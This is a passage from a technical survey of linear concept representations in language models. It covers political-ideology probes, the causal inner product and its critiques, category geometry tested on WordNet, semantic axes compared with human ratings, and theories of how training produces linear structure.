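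Party membership could account for much of the 0.85 correlation. Suppose the two parties were equal in size and every Democrat had a more liberal score than every Republican. A probe that detected only party, and ranked the members of each party at random, would have a Spearman correlation of 0.75. Under these simplified assumptions, an overall correlation of 0.85 implies a correlation of about 0.4 within each party. That is some evidence of a scale from liberal to conservative, but much weaker evidence than the overall correlation appears to be.

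Other results support the interpretation as a scale. Non-linear probes scored between 0.84 and 0.87, so they added little. Probes fitted only to lawmakers also predicted the political slant of news outlets when the model imitated those outlets, with a correlation of 0.80 in Llama 2. Kim and colleagues then intervened on the most predictive heads and made the models' writing more liberal or more conservative, which is evidence that the models use this information as well as that probes can read it.

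Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the probing on newer models. The best heads reached 0.88 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.83 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and the results were similar for three earlier Congresses. When Nourji shuffled the lawmakers' scores, no stable set of predictive heads remained.

In a more demanding control, Nourji asked the models to reverse the letters of each politician's name, a task unrelated to politics. The best probes still scored between 0.68 and 0.77. Much of the signal therefore comes from the name itself, so a high score is weak evidence that the model has adopted a political perspective in order to write. The control scores are also close to the 0.75 that party alone would give in the simplified calculation.

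The readings are weaker outside the United States. For 695 members of the European Parliament of 1999–2004, the best attention heads in Nourji's study scored 0.42 in Llama 2, 0.46 in Qwen 2.5 and 0.67 in Llama 3.1. Nourji suggests this is because European members probably appear less often in English training text. The age of the data cannot be the main reason, because scores for members of Congress from the same years were 0.80 or more. The heads that best predicted ideology were largely the same for Congress and the European Parliament, but Nourji tested only whether ideology could be read from them.

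There is also causal evidence in several languages. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, shifted models' answers towards other ideological positions with a simple intervention on activations. A direction can still be too narrow or too broad. Nourji reports that Zhang (2025), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, found that a liberal–conservative direction carried over to detecting bias but not to simulating voters' preferences. Hu, Yang and colleagues, in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, argue that a single political axis can mix distinct concepts, and they probe several dimensions instead.

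### Where in the model the directions appear

Reading and steering usually work best in the middle layers. Tigges and colleagues found that sentiment directions from these layers transferred best from the template to real reviews. Lee and colleagues report in their survey that accuracy for place and time in Gurnee and Tegmark's work levelled off about halfway through the model. They also cite a 2025 study of six properties, including truthfulness, refusal and sycophancy, in which probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of 28.

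The pattern is only approximate, because the best layer varies between models. Kim and colleagues' best attention heads were in layers 15 and 16 of 32 in two models but in layer 24 in the third. Linear probes on OthelloGPT were already 91% accurate at the first layer tested and were most accurate near the last layer. The studies also differ in what they measure, since a head's output is only one contribution to the residual stream.

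Tigges and colleagues speculate that models form abstract concepts in the middle layers, because early layers have combined little information from different words and the last layers must prepare a specific next token. This would explain why a concept like sentiment is most accessible in the middle layers, but not why it is linear there. Lee and colleagues treat that as an open problem, because the mathematical arguments for linearity concern the final layer, where experiments have more often found non-linear structure.

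The choice of layer matters for causal tests too. Nanda and colleagues had to intervene on several layers before OthelloGPT's predictions changed reliably, possibly because later layers still receive information from before the intervention. A failed intervention at a single layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept.

### What a list of successes leaves out

Lee and colleagues' survey adds gender, plurality, translation between languages, honesty and many other concepts to the list. The list can't show how many concepts have directions, because researchers chose which concepts to look for, often expecting to find them, and failed searches are less likely to be published. The survey also covers only work that explicitly refers to the linear representation hypothesis.

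Researchers have published a few negative results. Park and colleagues found no common direction in Llama 2 7B for the relation between a part and its whole, although they found directions for gender and plurality using the same experiments. Other researchers found linear structure for common factual relations, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer ones such as companies and their chief executives.

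The successful studies also select which results to emphasise. Tigges and colleagues report the best layer for each method, and Kim and colleagues highlight the best heads. This is a reasonable way to find a direction, but the results overstate how well someone would do by choosing a layer or head in advance.

A fairer test would choose a broad set of concepts before looking for directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* comes closer by examining 36 existing datasets about a model's behaviour and personality. Steering worked on average for many of the behaviours but was unreliable for others, and on some individual prompts it had the opposite of the intended effect.

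## What do the angles between concept directions mean?

Researchers also measure the angles between concept directions, because a direction is most useful if moving along it changes one concept without changing others. These angles depend on the coordinates used to describe the model's representations, so the same model can have different cosine similarities in different coordinates. Researchers tend to treat a cosine similarity near 0 as a sign that two concepts are independent and a large one as a sign that they are related, but both interpretations need further argument.

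### One model, two sets of angles

At the final layer, a token's score is the dot product $\lambda\cdot\gamma$ of the activation and the token's unembedding vector. Suppose we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix $A$, and every final activation by $A^{-\top}$, the inverse of $A$ with its rows and columns swapped. Then

$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)\cdot(A\gamma)=\lambda^{\top}A^{-1}A\gamma=\lambda\cdot\gamma.$$

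Every score and probability stays the same, but the angles between unembedding vectors change. We can see this by adding the French words "roi" and "reine" to the two-word vocabulary used earlier and letting $A$ turn each unembedding vector $(x, y)$ into $(x+y, y)$. The activation for "Long live the" then changes from (4, −3) to (4, −7).

| Word | Unembedding vector before | After | Score in both |
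|---|---|---|---|
| king | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 4 |
| queen | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 1 |
| roi | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| reine | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | −3 |

The male-to-female direction, "queen" minus "king", was (0, 1) and is now (1, 1). The English-to-French direction, "roi" minus "king", is still (−1, 0). The cosine between the two directions has changed from 0 to −0.71, although the model would continue every text exactly as before.

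Training rewards a model only for its output probabilities, so, as Park and colleagues point out, there is no obvious reason for ordinary cosines to track meaning. This is the final-layer case of the coordinate problem that Yao and colleagues later stated in general. Unlike ordinary cosines, the dot product between a vector added to activations and a difference between unembedding vectors stays the same under any change of coordinates that preserves the output probabilities, and Park and colleagues built their answer on it.

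### From word pairs to steering vectors

They define a concept by *counterfactual pairs*, which are pairs of outputs that differ only in that concept. The pairs for male-to-female include "man" and "woman", and "king" and "queen". Two concepts are *causally separable* if every combination of their values exists. Gender and language qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian do not, because a word cannot change from English to both French and Russian at once.

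The earlier theorem about probes assumes that the difference within every male–female pair is a positive multiple $\alpha$ of one vector $\bar\gamma_W$, where $W$ stands for gender. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then $\alpha\,\lambda\cdot\bar\gamma_W$.

For steering, add $c$ copies of a vector $\bar\lambda_W$ to the activation. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" change by $\alpha c\,\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_W$. The log-odds of "roi" against "king" change by a multiple of $c\,\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_Z$, where $Z$ stands for language. A vector that makes the output more female without making it more French must therefore satisfy

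$$\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_W>0\qquad\text{and}\qquad\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_Z=0,$$

and the second condition has to hold for every concept $Z$ that is separable from gender. So a steering vector has to be perpendicular to the other concepts' unembedding directions. It does not have to be parallel to its own.

In the second set of coordinates above, gender's unembedding direction is (1, 1) and its steering vector is (0, 1). The steering vector's dot product with the language direction (−1, 0) is zero, so adding it doesn't change the output's language. Adding (1, 1) instead would also make the output more English. In the first set of coordinates, gender's unembedding direction and steering vector happen to be the same.

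### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues then choose a geometry to suit the concepts by using a *causal inner product*, in which any two causally separable concepts are perpendicular. An inner product has the form $\langle u,v\rangle=u^{\top}Mv$, where $M$ is a symmetric matrix that gives every non-zero vector a positive length.

With this choice, multiplying by $M$ turns a direction found from pairs of words into a steering vector. This is convenient because pairs of words are easier to find than pairs of texts that differ in exactly one concept. The method works because if $\bar\gamma_W^{\top}M\bar\gamma_Z=0$ for every separable $Z$, then $M\bar\gamma_W$ satisfies both conditions for a steering vector. Any other vector that satisfies them differs only in length, as long as $\bar\gamma_W$ and the directions of the separable concepts together span the space.

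To find $M$ directly, a researcher would need the directions of thousands of separable concepts. Park and colleagues avoid this with an assumption about the vocabulary: if you pick a word from it at random, with every word equally likely, learning that the word is French tells you almost nothing about whether it refers to a woman. In symbols, $\bar\lambda_W\cdot\gamma$ and $\bar\lambda_Z\cdot\gamma$ are uncorrelated across the vocabulary. Substituting $\bar\lambda_W=M\bar\gamma_W$, and the same for $Z$, gives

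$$\bar\gamma_W^{\top}\,M\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,M\,\bar\gamma_Z=0.$$

Here $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, which records how much each coordinate varies across the vocabulary and how the coordinates vary together. If $M$ is the inverse of this matrix, the left side shrinks to $\bar\gamma_W^{\top}M\bar\gamma_Z$, and the condition is the same as being perpendicular. Park and colleagues therefore use

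$$\langle u,v\rangle_C=u^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v.$$

Other choices of $M$ would also work. Requiring $d$ separable concepts to be perpendicular imposes $d(d-1)/2$ constraints on $M$, which has $d(d+1)/2$ independent entries, so $d$ numbers remain free (4,096 in Llama 2 7B). Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and say they have no principle for doing so. Changing these numbers stretches the concepts relative to one another. The $d$ concepts stay perpendicular, but the angle changes between concepts that are not separable, such as English-to-French and French-to-German, so a cosine of 0.4 between two such concepts depends partly on how the free numbers were set.

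The formula works on the four-word vocabulary. In the second set of coordinates, the covariance matrix has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying gender's direction (1, 1) by the inverse gives (0, 4), which is a multiple of the correct steering vector, and the inner product of gender and language is 0 again. But this relies on the vocabulary containing every combination of gender and language. If we delete "reine", gender and language become correlated in the remaining three words, and the formula gives a cosine of 0.5 between them. Real vocabularies have such gaps. For example, Llama 2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so the word has no unembedding vector of its own.

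### Twenty-seven concepts in Llama 2

Park and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts. Most were grammatical or semantic relations like those in BATS, the analogy test described earlier. Four were pairs of languages, and one contrasted common words with rarer synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". The number of usable word pairs per concept ranged from 4, for pronouns like "he" and "his", to 63, for singulars and plurals.

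To check that a direction exists, they left out one pair at a time, averaged the differences of the remaining pairs, and measured how far the omitted pair's difference extended along that average. For 26 concepts, the omitted pairs lined up much better than 100,000 random pairs of words. The exception was the part–whole relation, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

Under the causal inner product, the directions for most pairs of concepts were close to perpendicular, and most of the exceptions made sense. The verb forms overlapped with one another, as did the language pairs that share a language. Capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French-to-Spanish, perhaps because French and Spanish have similar rules for capitals while German capitalises all its nouns.

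The ordinary inner product also worked surprisingly well on Llama 2, where most separable concepts were nearly perpendicular. The causal version was clearly better only for some concepts, such as the direction from common to rare words, which had large ordinary cosines with many concepts it should be independent of. In Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, the ordinary inner product failed to reflect meaning, while the causal one still worked. Park and colleagues suggest the reason may be that Gemma uses the same vectors to read tokens in and to score them at the end. The choice of inner product therefore matters more in some models than in others, and the Llama 2 result doesn't show that ordinary cosines are good enough elsewhere.

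The word directions also worked as probes. Park and colleagues computed the French-to-Spanish direction only from pairs of words, then applied it to the activations of about 200 Wikipedia passages in each language. The resulting values were mostly negative for French and positive for Spanish. The male-to-female direction did not separate the two languages.

To test steering, they multiplied the male-to-female direction by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ and added the result to the model's final activation for 15 text fragments that it would otherwise have continued with "king". As the steering strength increased, the odds of "queen" against "king" rose steadily, while the odds of "King" against "king" barely moved. After "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely word, and at the largest strength "king" dropped out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "woman" became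 the most likely word, with "queen" second.

This experiment is less independent of the others than it looks. Adding a vector after the last layer changes the log-odds between two words by the vector's dot product with the difference of their unembedding vectors, regardless of the text. The result therefore confirms the geometry of the unembedding vectors, but it provides no evidence about how earlier layers compute with gender, a question Park and colleagues leave open.

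### Why "animal" should be perpendicular to "mammal minus animal"

Word pairs suit concepts with a natural opposite, but "animal" has no opposite, and the kinds of animal do not come in pairs. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to such concepts by requiring that moving along the "animal" direction make animal words more likely without changing the odds between one animal and another. A direction that also favoured dogs over cats would be a mixture of "animal" and "dog".

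This requirement fixes a length as well as a direction. For the odds of "dog" against "cat" to stay the same, the two words must have equal dot products with the animal direction. The same is true of every pair of animal words, so they all share one value, and by the same argument all other words share another. Moving the origin makes the second value zero. The animal vector then points along the animal direction, and its length is the value that the animal words share. Park and colleagues expect the words to scatter around the two values in practice, because training is unlikely to find an exact solution.

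Once concepts have lengths, we can meaningfully subtract one from another. "Bird" minus "mammal" is the contrast between the two. "Mammal" minus "animal" separates mammals from other animals and is zero for anything that is not an animal. Adding the animal vector should not affect the choice between mammals and other animals, so the animal vector must be perpendicular to "mammal" minus "animal" under the causal inner product.

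For example, let "animal" be (2, 0, 0), "mammal" (2, 3, 0) and "bird" (2, 0, 3). "Mammal" minus "animal" is (0, 3, 0), which is perpendicular to "animal", but "mammal" itself has a cosine of 0.55 with "animal". The cosine between "mammal" and "bird" is 0.31, which comes entirely from the animal part that they share. The theory therefore predicts a right angle between a category and what a subcategory adds to it, and substantial overlap between the vectors for related categories.

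A set of alternatives such as mammal, bird and fish forms a *polytope*, a shape whose corners are the vectors of the alternatives. Three alternatives form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. Both are simplices, shapes with the fewest corners possible for their number of dimensions. The animal vector should be perpendicular to the plane of the triangle formed by mammal, bird and fish.

### Tests on WordNet

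Park and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma-2B with WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They kept every category with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary, which left 593 noun and 364 verb categories. For each, they looked for a direction along which the category's words cluster tightly and stand apart from other words.

Park and colleagues fitted the noun vectors on 70% of each category's words and checked them on the other 30%. On a scale where category members should score 1 and other words 0, the held-out words averaged close to 1 for most categories and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might get the vector for "sandwich", the held-out words scored close to 0. The vectors therefore capture something that animal words share, including those not used for fitting. Results for verbs,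 and for nouns in Llama 3 8B, were similar.

They also checked whether adding a contrast between two broad categories disturbs a contrast within one of them. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the change in log-odds over all pairs of words.

| Contrast added | Change in that contrast | Contrast within a category | Change in that contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.1 ± 1.2 | mammal to reptile | −0.1 ± 1.2 |
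| fluid to solid | 9.8 ± 1.1 | crystal to food | 0.4 ± 1.5 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.4 ± 0.9 | athlete to player | −0.2 ± 1.1 |

The narrower contrasts hardly change on average, so the independence holds for the categories. It holds only loosely for the words in them, because a standard deviation of 1.2 means that the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile commonly change by a factor of about three in either direction.

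Finally, they measured the cosine between each parent vector and the corresponding child-minus-parent vector. With the causal inner product, the cosine was close to 0 throughout the hierarchy, as predicted, but with the ordinary inner product it was not.

### The same right angles from nonsense

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a blog post about the first version of this work, reports the results of running the published code on other lists of words. One set of lists covered emotions, with "mirth" and "bliss" under joy and "anguish" and "melancholy" under sadness. Another set was nonsense, with categories such as "toaster, penguin, jelly, cactus, submarine". The directions for joy and sadness looked perpendicular, though one might expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The nonsense categories also showed the predicted right angles and formed simplices.

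Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) developed the objection in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*. They found the same shapes in an unembedding matrix filled with random numbers and concluded that the results were trivially true in high dimensions.

The behaviour of random vectors partly explains the near-zero cosines between concept directions. In $d$ dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. That is 0.022 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096. Unrelated directions will therefore look perpendicular, so a near-zero cosine is weak evidence of anything. The same applies to the 27 concepts in Llama 2, where the overlaps between related concepts are more informative than the many values near zero.

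The causal inner product adds to the effect. Using it is equivalent to *whitening* the unembedding vectors, which means multiplying them by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}$, and then measuring ordinary angles. Whitening rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, which tends to push the vectors of different tokens towards right angles. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular.

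*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* illustrates that case with six tokens, *a* to *f*, and invented categories. Tokens *a*, *b* and *c* are "bleggs", and *a* is also a "lant". Suppose the six token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Under Park and colleagues' definition of length, the blegg vector is the average of the vectors for *a*, *b* and *c*, and the lant vector is the vector for *a*. The dot products of "blegg" with "lant" and with itself are both 1/3, so "blegg" is perpendicular to "lant" minus "blegg", as the theorem requires, even though the categories are meaningless. (The post uses the sum instead of the average, and with the sum the two are not perpendicular.) Gemma-2B has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so its token vectors cannot all be perpendicular, but Golechha and colleagues argue that the result should still hold approximately.

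The simplices are even easier to get. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and almost any handful of points in 2,048 dimensions forms a simplex.

### What survives the objection

A co-author of the WordNet study replied in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, conceding that the original experiments lacked baselines and describing several new ones, which are now in the published version.

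It also disputed the result for emotions. The critics' plot had not used a vector for joy. When the author estimated one from the critics' word lists, its cosine with sadness was positive, as the theory predicts for two kinds of emotion that share a parent concept. The value was 0.22, about ten times what is typical for random vectors in that many dimensions. According to the critics, Park and colleagues also argued that joy and sadness are causally separable, since some contexts make both more likely. The critics still worried about steering, because someone who adds joy may expect sadness to fall.

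The first new baseline replaced each category's parent with a random category. The cosines were then far from 0, as expected. If child and parent are unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between child minus parent and the parent should be about −0.71, because the difference includes the whole parent with a minus sign. High dimensions alone therefore don't explain the right angles in the hierarchy.

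The right angles remained in the second baseline, which shuffled the unembedding vectors, and this supports the critics. Park and colleagues show why in an appendix. If the child's words are a subset of the parent's, averaging random vectors over both lists gives a parent vector almost perpendicular to child minus parent. The invented bleggs produce right angles for the same reason.

So they estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words, which meant that a child category's sample was no longer a subset of its parent's. The cosine then fell to around −0.2 for the shuffled vectors but stayed close to 0 for the real ones.

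This control shows that the result is not trivial, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the one Park and colleagues draw. A shuffled category has no vector of its own, so its estimate is only an average of the sampled words, and any two samples give different vectors. Real animal words share a component that can be estimated from either sample. This is good evidence that category vectors are stable, though the held-out words had already supported that conclusion. The right angle adds less evidence, because it follows from the theory once all animal words have about the same dot product with the animal vector.

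The overlap between related categories is harder to explain away. Categories close together in WordNet had similar vectors, and the similarity between siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" disappeared when the vectors were shuffled. The polytopes are poor evidence, because a reader who drew words at random from Gemma's vocabulary also got simplices, although the points lay closer to the centre than those for animals. Park and colleagues replied that their contribution was to define vectors with lengths, which leads naturally to polytopes. The informative prediction is that the words of each category gather at its corner of the polytope, and in Gemma they do so with some scatter.

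In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) still cite the polytopes and right angles as results without a random baseline, which overlooks the later controls. Their own tests do include a random baseline. A linear probe on whitened unembedding vectors confused animals with plants 9% of the time in Gemma-2-2B and 12% in Phi-2, against 50% when they mixed the two lists at random. This supports the claim that the vectors contain category information, but not the claim about angles, because whitening is an invertible linear change, which can change angles but not whether a flat boundary can separate two groups of words.

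*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) proposes another way to describe hierarchies, without using angles. It treats a concept as a region, the set of points that pass a threshold on each of several attribute directions. "Bird" might require "has feathers" and "lays eggs", and "eagle" adds "can hunt", so the region for "eagle" lies inside the one for "bird". Xiong used this method to recover parts of the WordNet hierarchy from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Scores on a measure combining precision and recall were mostly between 60% and 77%, well above a random baseline. Ma and Wolfinger found that the method's accuracy was close to chance on two smaller models, so it is unclear how widely it applies.

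### Angles that match human associations

Outside the WordNet hierarchy, these studies mostly use concepts that ought to be independent, such as language and gender. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, instead studied concepts that people associate with one another, such as beautiful and soft. They drew on a psychology tradition, begun in the 1950s, of asking people to rate words on scales like good–bad and fast–slow. Ratings on dozens of scales usually reduce to about three dimensions: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive).

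Their human data came from a recent survey of 1,750 people, approximately representative of the US population. It covered 360 words on 32 scales, with about 24 ratings per word on each scale. Kozlowski and Boutyline built a matching dataset from Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. For each word, they averaged the model's activations over four prompts, such as one asking the model to define the word. For each scale, they took ten pairs of antonyms, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible", and averaged the differences to get a *semantic axis*. They took all activations from one layer in each model, about 30% of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger one.

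They first projected the 360 words onto each axis and compared the results with the human ratings. The correlations were positive for all 32 axes, ranging from just above 0.3 to above 0.8, and were slightly higher in the smaller model. Since the axes were built without human ratings, this is good evidence that many of them measure roughly what their names suggest. However, an axis with a correlation of 0.3 captures only a little of what people mean by the scale.

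They then compared the axes with one another. If people who rate a word as beautiful also tend to rate it as soft, those two scales are correlated in the survey. The cosine of the angle between two axes closely followed the correlation between the corresponding scales. This goes beyond the first result, which concerned the positions of particular words.

The axes also share a few dimensions. If 32 axes of equal length were all perpendicular, any three dimensions could account for only about 9% of their variation. The best three accounted for more than 45% in the 3B model and more than 33% in the 70B model. Together, these matched the survey's three dimensions well, and the first corresponded to good versus bad in both. The second and third did not match one for one, so the models reproduce the overall space of human ratings better than they reproduce potency and activity individually. Two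 Qwen3 models gave similar results.

### Spillover

Kozlowski and Boutyline also tested whether these angles affect what a model does. They asked the model whether it associated a word, such as "piano", more with "beautiful" or with "ugly", and recorded the probability of each answer. Then they added a vector along another axis, such as soft–hard, a third as long as the activation, to the activations at the word "piano" and asked again. They repeated this for all 360 words and every combination of axes, in both directions.

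Steering a model along one axis also changed its answers on others, roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two axes. A model steered towards calling a piano beautiful also became more likely to call it soft. These side effects were much smaller in the 70B model, but so was the effect on the intended scale. Kozlowski and Boutyline therefore attribute the difference to the larger model being harder to steer in general, not to its concepts being more independent.

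Simple geometry would produce this pattern. Suppose the model's beauty score is the dot product of the activation with (1, 0), and its softness score is the dot product with (0.6, 0.8). Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises beauty by 1 and softness by 0.6, so the spillover equals the cosine. A real model may not work this way, but we would expect these results if it roughly did.

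The source of the overlap is also uncertain. As the earlier example of cat and happy texts showed, a difference in means picks up everything that differs between the two groups. The beautiful words among the antonyms may also be softer and more pleasant than the ugly ones, in which case the axis will contain some softness even if the model has a separate direction for beauty alone. The experiment shows that axes built in this common way spill over, but not that every possible beauty direction would.

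Kozlowski and Boutyline suggest that properties such as true–false, good–bad and safe–dangerous could be simpler to monitor if they share a few dimensions. But sharing dimensions also makes it harder to change one property without changing the rest.

### Why both geometries can be right

Beautiful–ugly and soft–hard are causally separable, since there are beautiful hard things, such as diamonds, and ugly soft ones. A causal inner product must therefore make their directions perpendicular. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that related scales overlap. These results are compatible because causal separability depends on which combinations are possible, while the overlap reflects which are common. Height and weight, for example, are correlated, but a person can still be tall and light or short and heavy.

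The causal inner product is designed to remove correlations between separable concepts, but the ordinary cosine retains them. The two studies also used different vectors. Park and colleagues analysed unembedding vectors at the end of the model, while Kozlowski and Boutyline used activations from earlier layers.

The assumption behind $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ may also fail for everyday scales. Knowing that a random word is French may reveal little about gender, but if beautiful words tend to be soft, knowing a word's beauty does reveal something about its softness. The formula could then give an angle other than 90° for two separable concepts, as it did when "reine" was missing. Neither study computed the 32 axes under the causal inner product, so nobody has yet reported how far off the formula would be.

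Steering can change one concept without changing another even when their axes overlap, provided that we know which vectors the model uses to read each concept. In the example of beauty and softness, adding (0.8, −0.6) raises beauty by 0.8 and leaves softness unchanged, because this vector is perpendicular to the one used to read softness. Park and colleagues use the same construction to turn word directions into steering vectors. At the final layer, the vectors used to read concepts are differences between unembedding vectors, which anyone with the weights can compute. Park and colleagues' technique does not extend to the middle layers, and they call the geometry there an important open question.

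## Why would training produce linear structure?

Training adjusts a language model's weights only to improve its predictions of the next token. Nobody designs concept directions into the model, so linear structure must come from patterns in the text, the softmax, the training procedure or the way layers read activations. Researchers have proposed explanations of each kind and have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

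### Words that keep the same company

The word-vector methods word2vec and GloVe learn only from how often words appear near each other. A common measure of this is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)=\log\frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}.$$

It is zero if two words appear together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Suppose training finds vectors whose dot products equal it, so that $w_i\cdot w_j=\mathrm{PMI}(i,j)$. Suppose also that "beard" is four times as likely near "king" as near "queen", and four times as likely near "man" as near "woman", and that the two ratios agree for every other word $\chi$ as well:

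$$\frac{p(\chi\mid\text{king})}{p(\chi\mid\text{queen})}=\frac{p(\chi\mid\text{man})}{p(\chi\mid\text{woman})}.$$

The logarithm of the left side is PMI(χ, king) − PMI(χ, queen), because the overall frequency of $\chi$ cancels. Doing the same on the right gives

$$w_\chi\cdot(w_\text{king}-w_\text{queen})=w_\chi\cdot(w_\text{man}-w_\text{woman}).$$

For "beard", both sides equal log 4, or about 1.39. If the word vectors span the whole space, only one vector can have a given set of dot products with them, so the two differences must be the same vector.

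This leaves unexplained why the ratios should agree and why dot products should equal PMI. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016) derived the equality with PMI in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* by treating text as a random walk through a space of meanings in which words are spread evenly in all directions. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) object in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* that, under this model, the main patterns in the PMI matrix would all be equally strong. In real text, their strengths vary widely.

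Korchinski and colleagues instead start by giving each word a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine. Each attribute multiplies the chance that two words appear together by its own factor, independently of the others. The ratio for "king" and "queen" then exactly matches the ratio for "man" and "woman", because both pairs differ only in the feminine attribute. Taking the logarithm turns the product of factors into a sum, and each word's vector becomes a sum with one part per attribute.

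The model also accounts for two earlier observations. Analogies work better when researchers build vectors from the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio than from the ratio itself, and Korchinski and colleagues confirmed this on Wikipedia. Analogies also still work when researchers delete the co-occurrences of the word pairs that form them, such as "king" with "queen". This fits the model, in which many other words carry the same attributes.

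### What the softmax and gradient descent add

A language model predicts from whole texts rather than single neighbouring words, so *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) adapts the argument by assuming that a text determines some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not whether it is male or female. The paper also assumes that the text influences the next token only through the concepts it determines, and that every combination of concept values has its own token. Its mathematical model has no transformer layers, only one freely trainable vector for each kind of text and one for each token, combined by the usual softmax.

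Their first theorem uses the co-occurrence argument, but with texts instead of neighbouring words. If the odds of female versus male are the same in every text that leaves gender open, then "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man", at least within the space that those texts span. This condition holds when concepts are independent, though real concepts often are not independent.

The second argument concerns texts that settle the gender. After a text that requires a female word, the probability of "king" should be zero. A softmax can only approach zero, so training keeps pushing the scores of "queen" and "king" further apart. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) for texts that require a female word and (−1, 0) for texts that require a male one, and write $(a, b)$ for "queen" minus "king". In Jiang and colleagues' simplified version of the problem, the loss, the quantity that training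 reduces, is

$$e^{-a}+e^{-a}=2e^{-a}.$$

Gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Here it increases $a$ and leaves $b$ unchanged, since $b$ doesn't affect the loss. If "queen" minus "king" starts at (0, 1) and "woman" minus "man" at (0, −1), they point in opposite directions. By the time $a$ reaches 5 they are (5, 1) and (5, −1), with a cosine of 0.92, and the cosine approaches 1 as training continues. If the values of $b$ were 100 and −100 instead, the loss would be the same but the vectors would be far from parallel. The alignment therefore comes from the training procedure, which is why researchers call it an *implicit bias* of gradient descent.

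Jiang and colleagues prove this for any two distinct activations that stay fixed during training. If training also changes the activations, and all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the difference between the two activations also lines up with the differences between tokens. But the proofs cover only one concept and two kinds of text, which is a small part of next-token prediction. They also describe only the limit of infinite training. In the example, $a$ grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from 5 to 10 takes about 150 times as long as reaching 5.

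Jiang and colleagues also ran simulations. They generated data with three to seven concepts, random dependencies between them and random probabilities, then trained vectors to predict the concepts from incomplete information. The token differences for a concept had average cosines of 0.97 to nearly 1 with one another, and of 0.97 to 0.99 with the corresponding activation differences. Unrelated vectors would have an average cosine of zero. The structure appeared even though the random data did not satisfy the first theorem's condition on the odds, and it remained when they left out some texts and some combinations of concepts.

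In Llama 2 7B, the agreement was only partial. Jiang and colleagues took passages from books in two languages, computed the average difference in the model's activations, and compared it with the 27 word-pair directions that Park and colleagues used. The French-to-Spanish difference matched related language directions best, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations.

The account may also explain why ordinary cosines worked fairly well in Llama 2 even though the output probabilities don't determine them. Gradient descent depends on the coordinates in which it runs, so it can make ordinary angles meaningful when the loss alone does not. The account doesn't explain why ordinary cosines failed in Gemma-2B.

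### Facts as linear maps

If these pressures act on every concept, it is odd that some facts a model knows have linear structure and others don't. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied 47 relations, such as a musician and their instrument, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They used only facts that the model got right. For each relation, they looked for one matrix $W$ and one offset $b$ such that

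$$o\approx \beta Ws+b,$$

where $s$ is an earlier layer's activation at the last token of the subject ("Miles Davis") and $o$ is the final activation from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). They measured how $o$ responds to small changes in $s$, and averaged the result over eight examples to get $W$. The constant $\beta$ corrects for the average's tendency to underestimate the size of the change.

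For almost half the relations, the map gave the same first token as the full model more than 60% of the time. For companies and their chief executives, no linear method tested got above 6%, although GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies.

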